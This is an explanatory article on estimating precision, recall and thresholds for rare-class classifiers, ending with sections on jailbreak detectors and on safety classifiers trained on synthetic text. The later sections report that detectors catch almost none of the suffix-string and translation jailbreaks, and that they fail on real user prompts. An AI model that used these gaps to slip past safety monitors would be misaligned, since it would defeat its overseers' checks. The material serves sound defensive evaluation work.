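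User reports are a similarly convenient source of labels for online platforms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. This share correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Many people don't report the rule-breaking content they see, and some go looking for it.

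Labelling only flagged items is the most common shortcut. A random sample of flagged items is enough to estimate precision but not recall, because every missed positive is among the unflagged items. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple filter from ten words typical of toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million labelled comments from news sites, of which 5.9 per cent were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95 per cent and its precision 58 per cent, but its recall was only 33 per cent. Labelling only the comments it flagged would not have shown that it missed two-thirds of the toxic ones.

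### What a small sample can show

The random forest that Davoult and colleagues trained to find planets around the smallest stars flagged 17 simulated systems at its strictest threshold, 16 of them correctly. That is a precision of 94 per cent, but with only 17 items the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 99.9 per cent. If the true precision were 71 per cent, 16 or more would be correct only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 99.9 per cent, 16 or fewer would be about equally rare.

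The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 83 to 105 per cent here. It fails when the sample is small or the share is close to 0 or 100 per cent, and both are common in this kind of work. With ten times the data and the same share correct (160 of 170), the exact interval narrows to about 89 to 97 per cent.

If a classifier makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms.

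A test of that size would reject many good classifiers. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, then 3,000 items produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of none is only 22 per cent. A larger test can tolerate some false alarms and still establish the same limit:

| False alarms allowed | Benign items needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
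|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test. If they start with 3,000 items and add more until the result fits a row, the chance of passing a bad classifier rises above the stated 5 per cent. The items also have to be independent. Three thousand messages that a language model wrote from twenty templates are much weaker evidence than 3,000 messages from different users.

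### A worked example

Suppose that a safety classifier screens a million exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and an AI model's answer, and that 100 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 1,000, of which 80 are harmful. Another 15 harmful exchanges are among the 20,000 with scores just below the threshold, and the last five are somewhere in the remaining 979,000. Its true recall is 80 per cent. The developer doesn't know any of this except the sizes of the three groups, and can afford 10,000 labels. One reasonable plan is to label all the flagged exchanges and a random sample from each of the other groups:

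| Group | Exchanges | Really harmful | Labelled | Harmful ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 15 | 4,000 | 3 |
| All the rest | 979,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 83 |

Precision is 8 per cent, with no sampling error, because the reviewers have labelled every flagged exchange. To estimate recall, the developer has to scale up the samples. The reviewers found three harmful exchanges in a fifth of the middle group, so the estimate for the whole group is 15. They found none in the sample from the last group, so the estimate there is zero. The estimated recall is 80 / (80 + 15 + 0), or 84 per cent, which is close to the true value.

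The estimate is much less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 means that up to about 3 in 5,000 of the remaining exchanges could still be harmful. That would be about 587 misses among 979,000, so recall might be as low as 80 / (80 + 15 + 587), or 12 per cent. The count for the middle group is also uncertain, since finding three in 4,000 is consistent with about 3 to 44 harmful exchanges in the group, but this hardly affects the lower limit.

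To raise the lower limit on recall to 70 per cent, the reviewers would have to label about 140,000 of the low-scoring exchanges without finding a harmful one. That group contains five harmful exchanges, so a sample that large would have about an even chance of including at least one. For a class this rare, a developer can measure precision in a day or two, but showing that recall is high may take too much labelling to be practical.

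Lawyers face the same difficulty when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000. True recall is 25 per cent. If reviewers label 100 documents from each group, the estimates average 31 per cent. In about one such sample in twenty, the reviewers find no relevant documents in the unretrieved group, so they estimate recall at 100 per cent. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have a reason to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document.

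Webber compared several ways to calculate an interval for recall. In simulations based on legal searches, the usual normal approximation, nominally a 95 per cent interval, contained the true recall 86 per cent of the time on average. The method he recommends did so 95 per cent of the time. It starts with a broad range of possible numbers of relevant documents in each group, updates that range with the sample, simulates many values of recall from the updated range, and takes the middle 95 per cent. For one entry in a 2009 search contest, the estimated recall was 0.778 and this method gave an interval of 0.451 to 0.928, while the normal approximation extended to an impossible 1.070. For the million exchanges, Webber's method gives a lower limit of about 14 per cent, so the pessimistic result does not depend on the rule of three.

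### Where to spend the labels

Dividing items into groups (strata) by score is the main way to learn more from a fixed number of labels. A simple random sample of 10,000 from the million exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average, compared with the 83 in the stratified sample. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the developer samples at random within each stratum and scales each result by the stratum's size. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels.

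The best number of labels for a stratum with *N* items and a share *p* of positives is proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Strata need more labels when they are larger or have a more even mix of positives and negatives. Since *p* is unknown, Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum first. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot result, so that a stratum with no positives in its pilot still gets further labels. They also recommend strata with equal numbers of items rather than equal score ranges.

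In their tests on the news comments, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while badly chosen strata saved no labels. The aim was to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter had let through to within a fifth of its true value, which was 4.1 per cent. An estimate that accurate puts the filter's recall between 29 and 38 per cent. With random sampling, estimating a share *p* this accurately takes about 96(1 − *p*)/*p* labels, which is roughly 2,250 for 4.1 per cent and 96,000 for one in a thousand. With only 20 missed exchanges among 999,000, the formula gives more labels than there are exchanges, so the reviewers would have to read most of them.

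*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. This case was favourable because most paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9, leaving few in the low-scoring strata. A classifier trained on simulated data may miss real positives that look nothing like its training examples, scoring them close to zero.

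Weighted sampling takes the idea further by giving each item its own chance of selection. Pinterest's system draws posts with a probability proportional to

*w* = views × (score^*γ* + *ε*),

in which the score comes from an existing safety model and *γ* sets how strongly the sample favours high scores. The small constant *ε* gives even the lowest-scoring posts a chance. To undo the favouritism, the estimate weights each labelled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post with a tenth of the chance counts ten times as much. Dobi and colleagues report that this put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as selection by views alone.

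Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In the team's simulation with 10,000 labels, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46 per cent, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. At 4, the sample contains few low-scoring posts, each with a very large weight, so a single violation among them can shift the estimate substantially. When the simulated safety model became much worse at recognising violations, the interval widened by 63 per cent, but the estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the true value on average.

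Planted test items can supply positives where real ones are too rare. If a developer adds 300 known harmful exchanges to the stream and the classifier flags 240, recall on those exchanges is 80 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 75 to 84 per cent. The developer doesn't have to search for positives, and the test also covers the software around the classifier. However, it measures recall only for the kinds of harm the developer thought to plant. Recall on real positives may also differ. In the Space Warps search for gravitational lenses, it was lower for known real lenses than for planted ones. Planted items can therefore reveal a serious failure, but a good result on them is weak evidence of good recall on real positives.

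### Combining machine labels with human ones

A language model can label far more items than people can. At Pinterest, machine labels cost about 95 per cent less than human ones. On their own they give a biased estimate, since the model makes mistakes and more labels only repeat them. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure this bias and subtract it:

estimate = judge's rate on all items − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

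Suppose a language model, the "judge", labels 12 per cent of 100,000 exchanges as harmful. People label a separate random sample of 1,000 and find 100 harmful ones, or 10 per cent. The judge labels 125 of the same 1,000 as harmful, or 12.5 per cent, so it overestimates the harmful share by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the original 12 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 9.5 per cent.

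The gain depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 41 of the 1,000 exchanges, the standard error is 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the human labels alone. Matching that standard error with only human labels would take about 2,200 of them. The judge can be biased, but the human-labelled exchanges must be a random sample from the same stream. If people label only the cases they find interesting, they measure the judge's bias on those cases, which may differ from its bias on the whole stream.

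*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The older method treats the judge as a classifier and applies the formula for estimating prevalence from a flag rate, using the judge's recall and false positive rate measured on the human-labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. They also describe a tuned version of it that multiplies the judge's rates by a number *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 gives standard prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

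Tuning *λ* is essential for rare classes. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that the judge finds 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of the others. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the untuned estimate has about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, because nearly all of the judge's positives are mistakes. With the best *λ*, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 7 per cent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if the machine labels are uninformative, as many human labels are needed as without a judge. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns practitioners against assuming that it does no harm to add whatever machine labels they have.

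A judge may be more useful for choosing what people should read. In the worked example, it could screen the 979,000 low-scoring exchanges, and people could then label everything it flagged as harmful. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) lists methods that combine the two uses, including one that sends people the items with the least certain machine labels and corrects for unequal chances of selection. The rule of three still applies to exchanges that both the classifier and the judge classify as harmless.

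### When the labels are wrong

The intervals so far account for chance in the sampling but not for labelling errors. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful. In the sample of 5,000 low-scoring exchanges, they would wrongly label about five as harmful. Each sampled exchange stands for about 196, so these errors would add nearly 1,000 false misses to the estimate and lower the estimated recall from 84 to about 7 per cent.

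Reviewers distort estimated recall much less when they overlook harmful exchanges than when they label harmless ones as harmful. If they overlook a tenth of the harmful exchanges in every group, the counts of harmful exchanges that the classifier caught and missed both fall by a tenth, and estimated recall stays the same on average. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for prevalence. When 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule and 0.1 per cent of harmless content is mislabelled, about half of the measured violations are false. They therefore adjust their language model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

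Checking for false positives takes little work when positives are rare. The reviewers in the example would report only about a dozen harmful exchanges outside the flagged group, and an expert could recheck them all. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate jumps, its system labels the same posts again, and experts examine the positives that affect the estimate most before anyone accepts the change as real.

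Reference labels in astronomy have the same weakness. Sevilla-Noarbe and colleagues used the COSMOS field, where about 114,000 objects are labelled as galaxies and only 12,000 as stars. If the 2 per cent error rate for galaxies in the Hubble-based labels had applied to the whole sample, almost one in five of the labelled stars would have been a galaxy. The team did not correct for this because the errors occurred among objects fainter than those in its tests.

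A judge's false positives matter more when the class is rare. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses language models to judge whether other models' answers follow a state's line. In a check of 200 cases, one judge produced three false positives and another produced one. The paper treats a false positive rate of up to 1.5 per cent as negligible. At its reported prevalence of 10.9 per cent, false positives would make up at most about an eighth of the measured positives. In a million exchanges of which 100 are harmful, the same rate would produce about 15,000 false positives.

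*Catching One in Five* (2026) also describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions. If a judge like this makes no false positives and flags defects in 10 per cent of conversations, the true rate is about 50 per cent. The judge in the paper flagged no defects in one data set. Without separate human labels, no correction can turn a reported rate of zero into an upper limit on the true rate.

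A developer who wants to show that a failure rate is below some limit *α* can adjust the limit for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the adjusted limit on the failure rate the judge reports as *f* + (*r* − *f*)*α*, where *r* is the judge's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. With a limit of 1 per cent, a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the adjusted limit is about 2.9 per cent. More than two-thirds of that comes from the judge's false positives, so a small error in measuring *f* can decide whether the system passes.

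Human labels also depend on how much agreement among raters is required. At least ten people rated each of the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said so. Requiring more agreement makes the toxic class smaller, which changes any filter's measured precision and recall. A majority vote removes most careless mistakes. If three reviewers each independently mislabel 1 per cent of harmless items, the majority is wrong on about 0.03 per cent.

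But reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent, because the same borderline items tend to confuse them all. Dobi and colleagues found that most of their language model's false positives came close to breaking the rule. When a widely viewed post repeatedly turns up as a violation, Pinterest's experts decide whether the policy is unclear, the threat is new or the label is wrong. If the policy is unclear, they clarify it, because adding reviewers would measure the disagreement more accurately without resolving it.

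## How is the threshold chosen, and does it hold on real data?

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, so a developer with a labelled real sample still has to choose one. Some developers base the choice on how bad each kind of error is. Others decide what precision or recall they need, or what share of harmless items they are willing to flag, and use a set of scored examples to find a threshold that meets that target.

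### Weighing the cost of each error

Suppose that an item is positive with probability *p*. If the developer flags it, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that this is a false positive, which costs *C*_FP. If the developer lets it through, there is a chance of *p* that this is a miss, which costs *C*_FN. Flagging is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*)*C*_FP is less than *pC*_FN, so the rule is to flag if

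*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If missing a harmful message is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold is 1 per cent. If an astronomer thinks a wasted search is nine times as bad as a missed planet, the threshold is 90 per cent. The same classifier can therefore be set to favour recall when misses cause severe harm, or precision when telescope time is scarce.

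Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. In his example, a bank that refuses a credit card transaction gains $20 if it was fraudulent, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 transaction, a wrong refusal leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and a wrong approval leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing. The bank should therefore refuse if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8 per cent. For a $10 transaction, the threshold is about 40 per cent.

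The harm from an error also depends on what happens to flagged items. A false positive usually does less harm if it only sends a message to a reviewer than if it blocks the message, so a platform may want a lower threshold for review than for blocking.

A developer who chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy treats false positives and missed cases as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object to this in prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can lead to death and a false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them.

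### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if *p* is close to the true probability. A classifier that meets this condition is calibrated. For example, about 80 per cent of the items it scores at 0.8 are positive. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

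Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers who look for them use a program called digest2, which gives each moving object a score from 0 to 100 based on a few images taken in one night. Objects that score at least 65 normally go on a public list for follow-up. Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*, tested digest2 on 19,999 simulated objects, of which 287 were near-Earth objects. If the scores were percentage probabilities, they would predict 1,349 near-Earth objects, 4.7 times the actual number. This is not a fault in digest2, because the score was designed for ranking, but an observer can't use the score as a probability in the cost formula.

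Singh and colleagues built a replacement, pneo, which weights every distance the object could have by how common such objects are in a model of the Solar System. Its probabilities added up to 284. An observatory can use such probabilities to compare the value of a possible near-Earth object with that of another target. At the threshold of 65, digest2 had a recall of 94 per cent and a precision of 48 per cent; at the same recall, pneo had a precision of 96 per cent.

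The simulated objects came from the same population model that pneo uses, so good calibration was expected. The team reports that pneo was still well calibrated on real objects from the follow-up list, but its precision was only 1.14 times that of digest2 at comparable recall, compared with twice on the simulated objects. This is partly because the simulated objects included fainter ones, and digest2 mistakes many faint, distant asteroids for near-Earth objects.

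Even correct probabilities become wrong when the prevalence changes. Elkan proves a correction for label shift. If *p* is correct at a prevalence of *b*, and the real prevalence is *b*′, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

For example, suppose half of the simulated examples are positive and the classifier gives a real item a probability of 0.9. If only 1 per cent of real items are positive, the correct probability is 8.3 per cent. If one in 10,000 is positive, it is 0.09 per cent. A platform with a threshold of 1 per cent for the corrected probability should flag the item in the first case but not in the second, where the uncorrected score would have to be above 0.99.

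Developers can also choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries many thresholds on a validation set and keeps the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. The chosen threshold depends on the prevalence of positives in that set, so the developer has to reweight the two classes if positives are rarer in real data.

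### Requiring a certain precision or recall

The harm done by each type of error is often hard to quantify, so many astronomers specify a precision or recall instead. *A Gaia-linked High-purity QSO Candidate Catalog in Selected Fields* (2026) sets thresholds for a purity (precision) of 0.97 or 0.98, because the catalogue supplies targets for follow-up observations of quasars. By contrast, *Wide Area VISTA Extragalactic Survey (WAVES)* (2025) describes a survey of relatively nearby galaxies that needs a completeness (recall) above 0.95 to meet its scientific goals, with purity kept high for efficiency.

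One classifier can serve both purposes. Hu, Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *A GPU-Accelerated Transient Detection Pipeline for DECam Time-Domain Surveys*, describe a network that separates real changes in the sky from image artefacts, with two recommended thresholds:

| Threshold | Real detections kept | Artefacts rejected | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.9% | 95.8% | Searches where missing a faint source is costly |
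| 0.6 | 97.5% | 98.9% | Searches with little time for inspection |

Raising the threshold removes almost three-quarters of the remaining artefacts and loses 1.4 per cent of the real detections. The team uses the lower threshold by default, partly to catch the faint flashes that may accompany gravitational waves. It can accept more false positives because later filters remove known asteroids, variable stars and objects with too few detections. In one search from 2025, these filters cut 909,714 objects to 7,646. The team then kept only the 2,737 discovered after 15 April, and people picked out 76 of those. The percentages in the table mostly describe simulated sources, because 137,232 of the 198,802 detections labelled as real in the team's data were artificial points of light added to the images.

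Other projects optimise a formula. *Euclid Bypass end-to-end simulations for spectroscopic galaxy clustering performance assessment* (2026) selects galaxies with reliable distances by maximising purity times completeness on simulated data. This led to a threshold of 0.97, with a purity of 0.74 and a completeness of 0.45. Another common choice, Youden's index, maximises recall minus false positive rate. *Filtering Interlopers with Photometry and Diagnostic Features* (2026) reports that the developers of a galaxy classifier rejected the threshold from Youden's index and chose a higher one, which reduced the false positive rate from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent with recall still at 95.1 per cent. Youden's index ignores prevalence, so it can be a poor guide when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 2,200 negatives for each positive, as in the Euclid lens search, raising the false positive rate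 by one percentage point adds 22 false alarms per lens.

A threshold chosen to reach a given recall still reaches it under label shift, but one chosen for precision does not. However, recall can fall when a classifier is applied to real positives instead of simulated ones, as happened with SuperNNova in the Dark Energy Survey.

### Setting a false positive budget

Developers of safety classifiers seldom have enough real positives to choose a threshold by recall, but they can collect plenty of harmless messages. They can decide what share *α* of harmless messages they are willing to flag, run the classifier on a calibration set of these messages, and set the threshold at the (1 − *α*) quantile of the scores. For example, with *α* = 5 per cent and 200 messages, the threshold could be the tenth-highest score.

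If a new harmless message comes from the same source as the 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible places in the ranking. Ten of these places are above the tenth-highest score, so the chance of a false positive is 10/201, or just under 5 per cent. This holds for any classifier and any shape of score distribution. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

The 5 per cent limit requires the new message and the calibration messages to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If harmless messages from real users tend to score higher than the calibration messages, more than 5 per cent of those harmless messages will be above the threshold.

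The 5 per cent is also an average over many possible calibration sets. The actual false positive rate of a particular threshold varies around 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for a set of 200 messages and about 0.7 points for 1,000. Guaranteeing a very low false positive rate requires a large set, because even a threshold at the highest of *n* scores guarantees only a rate of 1/(*n* + 1). In the earlier content-screening example, the rate had to be one in 12,000 for half of all flags to be right, so the developer would need at least 11,999 harmless messages.

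The calibration set contains no positives, so the method does not control recall at all. A useless classifier would also stay within the budget.

### A test of the budget method on real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether such thresholds hold for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to make an AI model answer requests it would normally refuse. They studied four detectors that use a language model's internal signals while it processes a prompt:

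- MTK compares the prompt's internal representation with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, layer by layer.
- GradSafe computes how the prompt would change the model's parameters in training, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is inclined to refuse.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal representations of MTK's reference prompts.

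The team's baseline was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They ran all their experiments on four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve kinds of attack.

First, they set thresholds for a 5 per cent false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied these thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. The false positive rates were:

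| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only one of the 20 combinations stayed within the budget. The team calculated that with a calibration set this small, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9 per cent, but most of the observed rates were higher. Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, where 19 of 20 combinations were also over budget.

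The excess false positives arose because the Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, one reason for the lower scores may be that the harmless reference prompts also included some different prompts from Dolly. The size of the calibration set does not explain the excess, since MTK had fewer false positives when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat than it had with the Dolly threshold.

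Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate down to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. But the higher thresholds also caught fewer attacks. MTK's average recall over the twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent on Llama 2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 per cent on Llama 3. Much of the earlier recall had come from thresholds that also flagged far too many harmless prompts.

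### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Results differed greatly between kinds of attack, which the averages did not show. After recalibration, MTK's AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.918 but its recall was 0.2 per cent for attacks that add a specially chosen string to the end of a request. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.902 and its recall 3.4 per cent for attacks that translate the request into another language.

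These figures are compatible because AUROC measures the average share of harmless prompts that an attack outranks, while recall measures the share of attacks that score above the threshold. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold and every attack scores just below it. Each attack outranks the other 950 harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches no attacks. This is the highest AUROC possible with zero recall at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the maximum is 0.99.

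MTK's results on Llama 2 come close to this extreme case. MTK caught 11.4 per cent of the attacks with an added string at a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at a rate of 7.6 per cent. A small calibration error could therefore make the detector look either excellent or nearly useless against these attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues also used a stricter budget of 1 per cent, which they consider more realistic for deployed systems. These are the averages on Llama 2, with thresholds from real users' prompts:

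| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% budget | Recall at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

At the 1 per cent budget, the perplexity baseline caught more attacks than MTK or HiddenDetect, although its AUROC was only slightly better than chance. It flags some unnatural-looking attacks almost perfectly but misses most fluent ones, so it ranks prompts poorly overall but still catches a useful number of attacks at a high threshold. Among the internal detectors tested on the four models, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average recall at this budget, 41.6 per cent. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, even that detector would produce about 240 false alarms for each attack it caught.

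Flores and colleagues explain the problem with AUROC in terms of misclassification costs, following work by the statistician David Hand. If the scores are calibrated, AUROC corresponds to an average of the classifier's costs over many thresholds, weighted according to the classifier's own scores. The relative importance of misses and false positives then depends on the model instead of on the harm they do. AUROC is still useful for checking whether a classifier can rank items, but a developer has to look at recall and false positive rate at the intended threshold to decide whether the classifier is good enough.

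### Repairs and limits

A developer can try to repair a detector that misses an attack by adding examples of that attack to its reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling the attacks with an added string, and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama 3, recall for these attacks rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average recall for the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral, recall fell from 43.8 to 32.4 per cent for the targeted attacks and from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent for the others. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones had much smaller effects. A developer who adds such examples therefore has to measure recall again for every kind of attack.

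The four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt them to evade the detectors, so recall could be lower against attackers who do. ToxicChat and WildChat are only proxies for the traffic of any particular service, and an automatic system assigned WildChat's "harmless" labels. Some of the detectors are the team's own adaptations, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the detectors.

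The recall figures also count attack prompts that would not have led the model to give a harmful answer. When the team checked 40 answers that one benchmark had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Missing half of the attacks may therefore allow much less than half of the potential harm. None of this affects the main comparison, in which the same detectors, at the same thresholds, produced far more false positives on real users' prompts than on curated ones.

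### Temperature scaling and the need for negatives

A classifier can rank new items well but score them all too low. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe this problem in a Polish safety classifier, which scores each text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts mostly phrased as instructions to an AI model. For sexual content, an early version had an AUROC of 0.93, but its average probability for actual positives was 0.21, compared with 0.78 on texts like those it was trained on. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would miss many prompts it ranked correctly.

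Temperature scaling is a simple way to adjust such scores. A neural network first computes a number *z*, which can be positive or negative, and then converts it to a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

The temperature *T* is normally 1. A higher value moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a lower one moves them towards 0 or 1. The developer chooses the value that works best on a labelled calibration set. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the items, so the AUROC for each category stays the same.

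Górski and colleagues fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the Gadzi Język prompts and tested a later version of the classifier on the other 348. The average F1 over the five categories was 0.493 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.603 with fitted thresholds, and 0.699 with both fitted thresholds and fitted temperatures. Two older calibration methods had reached only about 0.22, but the team had fitted those to an earlier version of the classifier, using data that resembled its training set. They conclude that temperature scaling transfers to new kinds of text and the older methods do not, but the difference may come from the calibration data.

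The second increase, from 0.603 to 0.699, is also puzzling, because a temperature combined with a threshold *t* only sets a cut-off on *z*:

*z* > *T* ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

A threshold on the original probabilities could have produced the same decisions. The most likely explanation is that the temperature let the team's search reach extremely low thresholds on those probabilities. For crime, the search selected a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025, which together flag anything with an original probability above about one in seven million.

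Such a low cut-off did well in the test because 505 of the 520 prompts are positive for crime and none is safe in every category. But the classifier flagged 100 per cent of safe texts as crime, so the cut-off would be unusable in practice.

Górski and colleagues then refitted the temperatures and thresholds, without retraining the network, on half of a mixed set of 4,522 texts, of which 1,741 were safe. On the other half, the share of safe texts with at least one flag fell to 5.5 per cent and the average F1 was 0.952. On Gadzi Język, the average F1 fell from 0.700 to 0.496. They found no setting that combined the high score on harmful prompts with a low false positive rate.

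Even the 5.5 per cent is optimistic for real traffic, because the mixed set came from the same sources as the training data and 4.7 per cent of its texts were also in the training set. When the team applied the same thresholds to four other Polish data sets, the false positive rates were 10.2, 33.4, 35.7 and 85.5 per cent. The highest rate came from social network posts that moderators had not removed. That data set counts these posts as negatives, but they often contained profanity and insults, and Baszta's developers had trained it to flag vulgar language wherever it occurs. Another Polish classifier, trained on texts that volunteers had labelled, flagged only 23.0 per cent of the same posts.

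## How are safety classifiers trained on synthetic text tested before release?

A developer who wants a classifier to recognise requests for help with chemical weapons can't collect many real ones, so a language model usually writes the training examples. In January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of this method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes one classifier that screens what users write and another that screens the model's answers. The researchers tested the classifiers on new attacks, with paid human testers and on real conversations. These tests measure different things, and none measures recall on real harmful traffic.

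### Writing examples from rules

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should block and allow. The chemical weapons constitution lists topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, and topics such as common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry as harmless. The team then produces the training text in four steps:

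1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each topic on both lists.
2. The model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests.
3. A second language model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Automatic tools translate, paraphrase or otherwise rewrite the examples without changing their meaning, so each keeps its label.

Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because each label follows from the rule behind the example. The team also adds ordinary harmless text, which comes from contractors rather than users' conversations.

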